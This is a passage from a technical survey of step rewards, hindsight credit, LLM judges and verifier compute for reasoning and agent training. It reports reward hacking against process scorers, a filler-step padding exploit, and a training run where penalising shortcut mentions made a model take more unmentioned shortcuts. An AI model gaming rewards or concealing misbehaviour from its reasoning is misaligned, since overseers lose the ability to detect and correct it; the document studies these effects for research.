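In one of the paper's examples, the policy had to maximise a fraction in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the true maximum is about 0.81. Its reasoning was tidy and scored 0.736, but the bonus was only 0.093 because the average score of the group's wrong attempts, 0.643, was subtracted. Convincing reasoning can therefore raise one wrong attempt's bonus relative to the others, but it can't raise the total bonus for wrong attempts.

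Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the average score of the wrong attempts only reduces noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. That can't be right, because an unchanged expected update would still have the bias that the subtraction is meant to remove. The expected value of ∇ log π is zero over all attempts but not over the wrong ones alone. The subtraction therefore acts as an extra penalty for wrong answers, which is probably why it works.

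The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with eight attempts per problem. The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Step bonus without centring | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 |

On two of these three benchmarks, the uncentred bonus was slightly worse than no bonus. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored higher than the stronger outcome-only baseline on three benchmarks, including MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), and lower on the other three, including AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%).

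*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) is stricter about when step scores may count. It uses them only when every answer in a group is wrong, which is when GRPO learns nothing. Groups with both right and wrong answers get ordinary GRPO training. All-wrong groups are common. After one pass of GRPO training on the MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy still had no reward on 39.9% of them, down from 45.6%. On a harder set, the share was 78.2%.

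For these groups, VeriGate adds each step's score to all later scores, subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the sums. The following table gives the published scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the answer check | 24.8 |
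| Product of step scores instead of the answer check | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, used for every group | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate evidently matters more than the form of the step reward. Adding it raises the crude product's score from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's finer credit adds about one percentage point more. The paper's main reported gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, VeriGate gained 3.0 over GRPO with the smaller policy, mostly on one benchmark, and 1.6 with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

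Agrawal and colleagues also detected reward hacking. They scored the trained policies' answers to a set of hard problems with the Qwen process model used in training and with Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the Qwen model and 0.03 under Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies were right less than 2% of the time, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score doesn't show better mathematics. But a large gap between the two scorers is a useful warning sign of reward hacking, and it is easy to check for.

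The VeriGate paper proves that the method's advantages do not change if a policy raises all the summed scores for a problem by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. Padding an attempt with filler steps does neither, so the proof does not cover it. Suppose a group contains only two wrong attempts, one with ten filler steps scored 0.9 each and one with three steps scored 0.95 each. Each step's sum runs from that step to the end of its attempt, and the average sum is 4.2. The first six filler steps have sums above the average, so training makes them more likely. All three steps of the short attempt have sums below it and become less likely. VeriGate therefore still has the weakness that PURE was designed to remove, though the gate confines it to problems on which every attempt failed.

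PROGRS and VeriGate both used scorers with 7 billion parameters, and both had less convincing results when the policy was as large as the scorer. Part of the gain for small policies may come from knowledge passed down from the larger scorer. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures leave out most of the computation needed to run the scorer.

### Step rewards in a very small model

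In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared process and outcome rewards without using a learned scorer. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths using GRPO. The process reward is the share of the model's steps whose results match a step in the reference solution, minus a penalty for attempts more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward is 1 for the right answer.

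| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

Rewarding steps worked ten points better than rewarding outcomes, so a reliable dense reward can help a weak model a lot. However, the process reward uses complete worked solutions, while the outcome reward uses only their last line. The experiment doesn't show that a learned step scorer, which must work without a reference, would do as well.

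The reasoning did not clearly improve either. On 45 questions examined more closely, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome training and 60% with the 0.9 and 0.1 mixture. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which credits process training with more valid steps. The process-trained model also deviated further from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average against 3.6, despite the penalty. Its matching steps may have been enough to reach the answer even among repetitions and contradictions.

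### Credit in hindsight

For agents, reference steps rarely exist, and a step's usefulness may be clear only once the attempt is over. Hindsight credit uses that later knowledge. It compares how likely an action was when the agent took it with how likely it is given that the attempt succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

In the mug example, the policy heats the mug first in 30% of all attempts and in 77% of successful ones (0.3 × 0.8 / 0.31). The ratio of the second share to the first is 2.6, which equals the success rate after heating first (0.8) divided by the overall success rate (0.31). For putting the mug down cold, the ratio is 0.32. A ratio above 1 means the action improves the chance of success.

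*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which estimates this ratio without training another model. After an attempt, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the policy's prompt and computes the probability that the policy now gives to each action it took. It divides each probability by the average over the attempt, multiplies by the discounted final reward, and adds the normalised result to GRPO's advantage. This takes 8.3% of training time, because the model only processes the existing attempt and doesn't generate new text.

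Dividing by the attempt's average is a shortcut, since the true formula divides by the action's own probability before the outcome is known. Suppose an attempt consists of two actions, a routine one and the decision to heat the mug. Once the outcome is known, the routine action's probability stays at 0.95, while the heating's rises from 0.30 to 0.77. The true ratios are 1 and 2.6, but HCAPO's are 1.10 and 0.90, so the routine action gets more credit than the decisive one. HCAPO ignores negative hindsight signals in successful attempts, however, so it doesn't actively discourage the heating.

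HCAPO still worked well in practice. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. WebShop attempts also took about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, is a closer competitor. Tan and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper and chose the version that divides by the standard deviation, which scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. The other version scored 75.2% on WebShop, more than HCAPO. The advantage of hindsight credit over GiGPO therefore lies more in not needing states to recur than in accuracy.

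*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the formula by dividing by the policy's own probability for the action. It trains a separate hindsight model to fill in a hidden action from everything before and after it. It also assigns rewards to sub-goals, such as finding the mug, because a single turn may be too small to judge. But the text after an action often reveals the action. If the next observation is "You heat the mug", a hindsight model can guess the hidden command whether or not heating was useful, so rare actions may look more important than they are.

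Zhang treats policy ratios, process reward models and judges as proxies for credit until someone calibrates them against the results of actually taking another action from the same state. For an agent in a simulator, a few dozen such comparisons would be a sensible test before training on hindsight scores.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Rewards can also change what a model writes about its own behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for satisfying the grader without doing the task properly was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

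*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), taken from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

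In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the likely cause was the penalty rather than training in general. The policy could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and writing about them less was evidently easier to learn. Google cites this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

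Process rewards for mathematics also apply to a model's written reasoning. They reward sound steps and do not punish admissions of misbehaviour, so their effect may differ, but they still push the policy to write reasoning that scores well. Developers who rely on a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour can avoid this pressure by rewarding only its actions and results.

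## The same model tested as actor and as judge

A language model that chooses actions badly may still be good at scoring them. Two studies compare these roles in the same environments, but only the second tests the same models in both roles.

### Acting directly or supplying a reward

Klissarov and colleagues used four domains: five hard web tasks from a benchmark called MiniWob, the word-guessing game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and three tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the direct version, GPT-4o chose every action. Its prompt contained worked examples, and it criticised and revised each choice before acting. In the indirect version, a language model supplied only the reward:

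1. A smaller open model (Llama 3 for text, PaliGemma for images) looked at two observations from the environment and picked the one that showed more progress towards the goal, or neither.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each observation a number.
3. A separate agent learned to act by reinforcement learning, without seeing the environment's own reward.

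The indirect version did well in all four domains, while GPT-4o matched it only on the web tasks. Other ways of getting a reward from a language model, such as asking for a number or for a program that computes one, each failed in at least one domain. Agents trained on the preferences averaged 89.9, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The robot results in that comparison used a version of PaliGemma with extra training. Without that training, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time on one of the three robot tasks.

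Klissarov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o acted badly because language models knew too little about how these environments respond to actions. To test this, they showed a model the current observation and an action, and asked it to tell the real next observation from a random one. The model did poorly even at this. When asked to write the next observation itself, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. They add that the failure in Wordle must also have had another cause.

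A model needs less of this knowledge to recognise progress than to act. A picture shows whether a drawer is open, but not which motor commands would open it, and the reinforcement learning agent can discover those by trial. The judge still has to know the rules. When the researchers changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the model's preferences had little to do with which states were better until the researchers explained the new rules in the prompt. With the normal rules, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal player, so what they call a reward model had learned something close to a value function.

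The result partly reflects the benefit of practice, not just the difference between acting and judging, because the agent in the indirect version practised in the environment while GPT-4o had only examples in its prompt. However, GPT-4o was more capable than the models used as judges, so the judges' success did not come from greater general ability. The researchers also trained PaliGemma to choose robot actions directly. They conclude that this can be more effective if only task performance matters, although the model then forgot its other abilities.

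The models date from 2024, and the explanation fits newer ones less well. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize reports that it needed no more actions than people did. R&D World reports that in a run with OpenAI's own adapter, it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on the levels it completed.

### One model as actor, judge and teacher

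In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as both actor and judge. Three were decision models, which answer a question with a choice and a probability for each option, or with a score from 0 to 1, instead of free text. These were JEV from TypeSafe AI, Decider v1.2 from Perplexity and GPT Decisions from OpenAI. They also put the same questions to two general language models with reasoning switched off. They queried one of these in two ways, and counting it twice gives six models in all.

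As actors, all six did badly on household tasks in which one sub-goal has to come before another. JEV completed 42.9% of ALFWorld tasks overall. It completed 70.8% of the tasks that asked for two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of those that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. A common failure was the one in the mug example, where the agent puts the mug down without heating it.

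The researchers collected 116 states in which the agent stood at the destination holding an object that was not ready. On average, JEV gave a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards the missing step. They then shortened the goal, for example from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug". The average probability of putting the object down fell to 2.5%, and that of actions towards the missing step rose to 77.6%.

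Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can identify the required step but tend to choose the easier one. The bandit players in an earlier section similarly worked out the right button and pressed another. The experiment shows that JEV can find the way to heat a mug, but not that it recognises that heating has to come first. Still, missing information about the order can't be JEV's main problem, because its success from these states rose only from 19.0% to 24.1% when the prompt explained that a mug must be heated before it goes on the table. The explanation helped Qwen3.8-27B more, by 12 to 17 points.

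As judges, the models scored single actions in recorded attempts. Liu and colleagues varied what the judge saw, either the attempt up to the action or the whole attempt. They also varied the question:

- The value question asks how likely the task is to succeed if the agent takes this action and the same policy then continues.
- The progress question asks whether the action made a useful contribution to the goal. It adds that later failure doesn't erase earlier progress, and that later success doesn't make a detour useful.

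A judge that has seen how an attempt ended can give the same answer to the value question for every action, because all the actions share one outcome. The table shows JEV's average scores on 462 whole attempts.

| Kind of action | Value question | Progress question |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved a sub-goal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Only the progress question clearly separates useful actions from useless ones. All six models showed the same pattern.

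Seeing the whole attempt matters because the use of an action often becomes clear only later. In one recorded attempt, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It first put the mug there cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. JEV answered the progress question as follows:

| Action | Seeing the attempt up to the action | Seeing the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
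| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The judge makes the same mistake as the actor when it isn't given the later steps. Given those steps, it rates going to the microwave much higher, but still below the premature placement.

### What the judge's scores add to training

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train other policies. After each attempt, JEV scored every action, and the training program added the scores to GRPO's advantage:

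A = A_outcome + λ · (s − s̄)

Here s is the action's score, s̄ is the average score over all attempts at the same task, and λ is 0.5. The question matters because if the judge sees the whole attempt and answers the value question perfectly, s equals the final reward R for every action. The extra term is then λ · (R − R̄), where R̄ is the average of these rewards. This raises or lowers every action in the attempt by the same amount, which GRPO already does.

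The table gives success rates in per cent for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

| JEV's question | What JEV saw | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO with outcome rewards) | – | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Value | Up to the action | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Progress | Up to the action | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Value | Whole attempt | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Progress | Whole attempt | 82.9 | 71.4 |

Combining the progress question with the whole attempt gave the best policy in both environments. That policy also finished sooner, completing 74.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 20 actions, compared with 63.6% to 69.5% for the other three settings. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run, and the trained policy runs without JEV.

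The policy trained with JEV's scores succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the model that supplied the scores. Training on outcome rewards alone reached 72.8%, so JEV's scores account for about 10 points of the 40-point difference. Training also used the environment's own check of success throughout, so the study doesn't show what a policy would learn from JEV's scores alone.

The WebShop results suggest that even some of JEV's apparent contribution has another source. Value scores for whole attempts provide little information about individual actions, yet the policy trained on them beat GRPO by 11.5 points. JEV's scores may have included partial credit for nearly correct purchases, or the baseline may not be fully comparable, since Liu and colleagues took the GRPO figures from the GiGPO paper. Asking the better question raised the result from 68.3% to 71.4%, a gain of 3.1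 points.

GiGPO, which needs no judge, beat the JEV-taught policy everywhere except on WebShop with the smaller policy. With 7 billion parameters, the JEV-taught policy scored 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, 6.4 and 1.6 points below GiGPO. Comparisons across papers are rough, but a judge's scores are evidently not the only way to get this kind of improvement, and not clearly the best way.

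The table's averages for JEV's four settings come from three tests of each trained policy, not three training runs. Scores from repeated training runs in the GiGPO experiments had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. On ALFWorld, the 13.6-point difference between the two questions when JEV saw the whole attempt is probably real. The 3.9-point lead over the best setting without hindsight is much less certain.

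Acting ability and judging ability may also still be related, because JEV was the only teacher. Among the other five models, the best actor, Decider v1.2, missed the fewest actions that achieved a sub-goal, and the worst actor, GPT-6 Luna, missed the most. That pattern is uncertain, because GPT-6 Luna's success rate rose from 34.3% to 55.2% on another set of ALFWorld tasks. Success rates can also understate an actor's judgement, because errors compound over a task.

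Both environments are text-based, and no attempt was longer than 30 actions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works for software engineering or other long tasks. They also note that a judge that filters actions while the agent is still working doesn't have access to what happens next, which is what made these scores useful.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Many people expect judging to be easier than doing because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. Checking a completed Sudoku means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while filling in the grid may take a long search. Similarly, it is faster to check a factorization by multiplying two large primes than to recover the primes from their product. In such cases the checker can ignore the dead ends that the solver had to explore.

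This argument applies to finished answers that have a short, reliable test. We can infer little from it about unfinished ones, such as half a proof. Checking can also become harder as the work grows. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, which makes it hard to tell whether the models are doing what people intended. JEV's scores for the cold mug fit these limits, because the judge did better than the actor only when it had information the actor lacked.

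*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) presents evidence against the general claim. Its hypothesis is that a model understands less than a person who generates equally good work. If g measures generation and u understanding on some task, then

g(human) = g(model) implies u(human) − u(model) > ε

for some reasonably large ε. One set of experiments measured understanding by asking models to pick the right answer from several candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking one. The gap grew when the wrong candidates were subtle. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always found the right summary among obviously wrong ones, but only 19% of the time among subtly wrong ones. People remained accurate in both cases.

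The hypothesis compares models with people and doesn't state that judging is harder for models than generating. For images, the models were more accurate at picking than at generating. The two tasks in the text tests were also unequal, because a model can write any of many acceptable summaries, but to judge summaries with subtle errors it has to detect the particular flaw in each wrong one. The same mismatch can arise between an actor and a judge, since the actor needs only one good route to its goal but the judge has to assess whatever route the actor took. The models are now several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than the warning that a model that writes good answers may not recognise them.

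Research proposals are harder to judge because nobody can test them quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal independently. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

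The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Some of the errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, worse than guessing.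 Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

People also found the task hard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Of the disagreements they discussed, 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 17% came from someone misreading the proposal. The 77% figure for experts therefore applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, and agreeing with experts does not prove a judgement right. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

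Models trail experts both at judging proposals, which *TASTE* tested, and at writing them, which *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested. *IdeaTaste* used more than 90,000 proposals from six models that had access only to literature up to 2025. In blinded reviews, experts rated the models' proposals below research that people published in 2026. The gap was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. The two studies have no common scale, so they don't show whether judging is harder for models than writing.

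## Choosing roles for a task and finding the part that fails

Every system needs a policy. Whether it also needs a verifier, a value function or more training depends mostly on five properties of the task, which the table lists in the order to check them.

| Question | Answer | What to add first | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check success exactly? | Yes | That program, as the verifier | Persuasive wording can't get a wrong attempt past it |
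| | No | A majority vote if answers match automatically, otherwise a judge or outcome reward model | A vote needs no training, but a judge needs a labelled test |
| Can the agent restore earlier states? | Yes | Nothing yet | Best-of-N is simpler than search and often as good |
| | No | A score for each risky action before the agent takes it | The agent can't try an action and go back |
| How often does the policy succeed unaided? | Usually | Nothing, or a vote | There is little left to gain |
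| | Sometimes | A verifier and several attempts | Right attempts exist, and something has to pick them out |
| | Almost never | A stronger policy, or search if its scores are accurate | A verifier has nothing to choose |
| How long is the task? | Short | Outcome scores | One score covers only a few decisions |
| | Long | A value or step score for each turn | It shows where an attempt went wrong |
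| Is there a budget for training? | No | A prompted judge | It works immediately |
| | Yes | Reinforcement learning on checked outcomes | It improves every later attempt |

The exact check comes first because measuring the policy's success rate requires a way to recognise success. If no program can do this, people have to label a sample of attempts.

The success rate has to be measured task by task, because estimating pass@k from a benchmark's average gives too high a figure. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average of 27% on competition maths would imply that it solves 96% of problems within ten attempts. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

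In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues consistently found that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers respond by building step-level signals.

### Replacing one part with a perfect one

When a system does badly, the quickest way to find the cause is to replace one part with a perfect version and see how much the result improves. Simulating a perfect verifier takes only labels for which attempts are correct. If a policy is right 20% of the time on every task, at least one of eight independent attempts will be right 83% of the time. This figure is called pass@8. If the verifier picks a right attempt only 50% of the time, selection loses 33 points, and the verifier needs work. If pass@8 is only 30%, no verifier can get the system above 30%, and the policy needs work.

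Other parts have stand-ins too, though some are only nearly perfect.

| Suspected part | Stand-in | What a large improvement means |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | True labels | Right attempts exist but the system doesn't choose them |
| Value function | Averages of many rollouts | Search follows the wrong branches |
| Policy | A much stronger model, or an expert's actions | The right actions are missing |
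| Predicted next states | The real environment | The agent plans from false predictions |
| Summary of the history | The full history | The harness drops something the agent needs |

Improving the policy and the verifier together can raise the success rate by more than the sum of the gains from improving each alone. If half of all pools of attempts contain a correct one, and the verifier finds it half the time when there is one, the system succeeds 25% of the time. Perfecting either part alone raises this to 50%, and perfecting both raises it to 100%.

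A verifier's failure can be broken down further, as *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) does for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote 500 programs per task. CodeT selects among these programs using model-written tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT's choice | 77.5 | 84.1 | 26.3 | 54.7 |
| Best possible choice from the same test results | 84.2 | 88.5 | 34.0 | 61.7 |
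| At least one right program | 90.7 | 93.9 | 42.9 | 80.3 |

The selection rule causes the gap between the first two rows, and the tests cause the gap between the last two. On BigCodeBench, the tests account for a loss of almost 19 points. A better selection rule can't recover them, because correct and incorrect programs often behave identically on the tests. On LiveCodeBench, the policy is the main problem, since for 57% of tasks none of the 500 programs is correct.

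Overall accuracy can also hide the successes that a selector breaks. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) separates these from the failures that the selector fixes. In 2,888 trials on LiveCodeBench with five attempts each, the first attempt was right in 72.3% of trials, and at least one attempt was right in 84.1%.

| Selector | Accuracy, % | Failures fixed, of 339 fixable | Successes broken |
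|---|---|---|---|
| A language model of the same family | 75.8 | 199 | 98 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0 | 80 | 2 |
| The task's public tests | 80.5 | 235 | 0 |

The language model and the model-written tests are almost equally accurate but need opposite fixes. The language model should override the first attempt less often. The tests rarely do harm, but on nearly two-thirds of trials the system fell back on the first attempt because no program passed the tests or there were no tests to run.

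### Testing a value function and a reward model

A value function should pass two tests, the first of which is calibration. To check it, an evaluator can take a few hundred states from recorded attempts, run rollouts from each using the policy that will actually continue from there, and group the states by predicted value. Rollouts from states with predictions near 0.7 should succeed about 70% of the time.

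A value function can pass the calibration test by predicting each task's average success rate at every state. If two possible next steps have true values of 0.3 and 0.7, a prediction of 0.5 for both is calibrated but useless for search. So the other test is to sample several next steps from the same state and compare their predicted order with their order from rollouts. With 32 rollouts per step, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.12 when both values are near 0.5, so pairs whose estimates differ by less than about 0.25 are best left out.

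Ranking results should be checked against the candidates available to rank. When Chen and colleagues tested judges for tree search, GPT-4-Turbo judged 94% of pairs correctly on grade-school maths, but its top choice was correct in only 60% of batches. Its score on a second ranking measure, which gives partial credit when a correct program is ranked second or lower, was only 2 points higher. Most of the misses must therefore have come from batches with no correct program, which is a fault in the policy.

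A useful way to test a reward model is to plot its score for the attempt it chooses, along with the true success rate of those choices, against N, the number of attempts it chooses from. If the score keeps rising while success levels off or falls, the model is being over-optimised, and the N at which success peaks is the largest sensible one. A single pool of labelled attempts can supply the whole curve. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 solutions per problem on AIME competition maths and averaged over 1,000 random draws for each N.

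Repeated checks need a test of their own, since they may share the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends collecting the policy's own wrong answers and running the verifier R times on each. If Xᵢ of the R runs accept wrong answer i, the chance that k checks all accept a wrong answer is estimated by the average of

C(Xᵢ, k) / C(R, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the verifier accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers every time and the other 90 never. One check accepts 10% of wrong answers. Two checks in a row also accept 10%, where independent checks would accept 1%.

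### More attempts, longer reasoning or more checking

Early work on dividing compute focused on how hard each question was. In 2024, Snell and colleagues chose between searching and revising answers based on how hard a question seemed. Bae (2026) notes in *Give Up to Get More* that their comparison left out the compute used to estimate difficulty.

Later work counted the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the compute for S solutions with V written checks each as

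C = S · (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 checks, selecting among 8 solutions costs as much as writing 520. Earlier comparisons had given voting and checking the same number of solutions, which made checking look efficient. At equal compute, voting won until the budget was large.

| Policy and test | Compute at which checking matches voting | Improvement over voting with more compute |
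|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

These crossover points depend on the verifier. A verifier trained for the job matched a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, so better verifiers should lower the crossover points. Checking helped most on hard problems, where voting is more likely to pick a wrong answer.

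A small scalar verifier mostly avoids the trade-off. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32 solutions by a 32-billion-parameter policy, reading the solutions without the reasoning that came before them. The scoring added 2% to the compute. A large verifier that wrote one check of each solution used over 50% more compute than generating the solutions did. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025.

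| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.9 |
| Vote among 32 | 66.6 |
| Highest score among 32 | 60.8 |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1 |

The highest score alone did worse than voting, but scores and votes together did better than either. The method in the last row picks the answer with the largest

average score − α · ln N / (n + 1)

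where n is the number of solutions that give this answer and α is 0.5. Among 32 solutions, a lone answer scored 0.95 gets 0.08, and one that twelve solutions share, with an average score of 0.6, gets 0.47. Two written checks per solution overtook this method only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the cost of 35 solutions.

Another way to save compute is to check only doubtful cases. *CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two attempts and a judge that uses little compute. If the attempts disagree or score badly, the system makes up to eight and sends the best four to a stronger judge. It reached 85.1% on maths and symbolic puzzles, the same as a vote among 16 attempts, with 59% less compute. A vote among eight attempts, which is a fairer comparison, reached 84.5%, and CoBa used 18% less compute than that. A simple rule that stopped sampling early reached 83.5% with about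 half of CoBa's compute, so much of the saving seems to come from stopping early.

Longer reasoning uses tokens that could otherwise go to more attempts. Suppose doubling the length of each attempt raises a policy's success rate from 20% to 30%, and the budget allows 16 short attempts or 8 long ones. With a perfect verifier, the chance of ending with a right answer is 97% for the short attempts and 94% for the long ones. With a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the chance is 69% for the short attempts and 77% for the long ones, because a larger share of the long attempts' accepted answers is right.

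People also have to divide a budget between tasks. If a policy solves a task with probability p, the value of one more attempt after k attempts is

p · (1 − p)ᵏ

which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). A ninth attempt adds 4.3 percentage points on a task with an 11% success rate, 1.7 on one with 2%, and 0.1 on one with 0.1%. Giving the hardest tasks the most attempts is therefore wrong when many of them are hopeless. Bae found that the best published rule of this kind captured at most 13% of the possible gain on hard sets of tasks, even when it had the true success rates. On easier sets it captured half or more.

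With an exact verifier and no information about the tasks, the best plan is to cycle through the unsolved ones. A related model's record on the same tasks can improve on this plan. For one very weak model, using such a record raised the share of maths problems solved from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Almost all of the gain vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers.

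### One budget, worked through

Suppose the compute limit is equivalent to 192,000 policy tokens, and an attempt has 8 steps of 1,000 tokens. A small scalar scorer has a tenth of the policy's parameters, so each token it reads counts as 0.1 policy tokens. A judge as large as the policy writes 1,000 tokens per verdict, and each token it reads counts as one full policy token. The tree search is a beam search that scores every candidate at every step.

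| Scoring method | Best-of-N: attempts | Beam search: candidates per step |
|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote | 24 | – |
| Small scorer that stores its earlier computation | 21 | 21 |
| Small scorer that rereads the whole attempt each time | 21 | 16 |
| Large judge that stores its earlier computation | 11 | 8 |
| One rollout from every new state | – | 5 |

For example, best-of-N with the large judge uses 17,000 tokens per attempt, with 8,000 to write it, 8,000 to read it and 1,000 for the verdict. Beam search with the same judge uses 3,000 tokens per candidate at each step, or 24,000 over eight steps.

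Whether the search is worth it depends on the scorer. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, 21 attempts include a correct one 35% of the time, so best-of-21 can succeed at most that often. Beam search with the small scorer uses the same amount of compute. It does better if its chance of keeping at least one sound partial attempt is above 88% at each step, because 0.88⁸ is 0.36 over eight steps. At 80% per step, it succeeds only 17% of the time.

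Scoring less often can also help. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scoring after several steps instead of after each one worked better with stronger policies, and usually with larger budgets. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a system that chose which intermediate states to check solved 51.8% of a set of maths problems with 54 verifier calls per problem, compared with 45.0% and 64 calls when every state was checked.

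### A coding agent with tests

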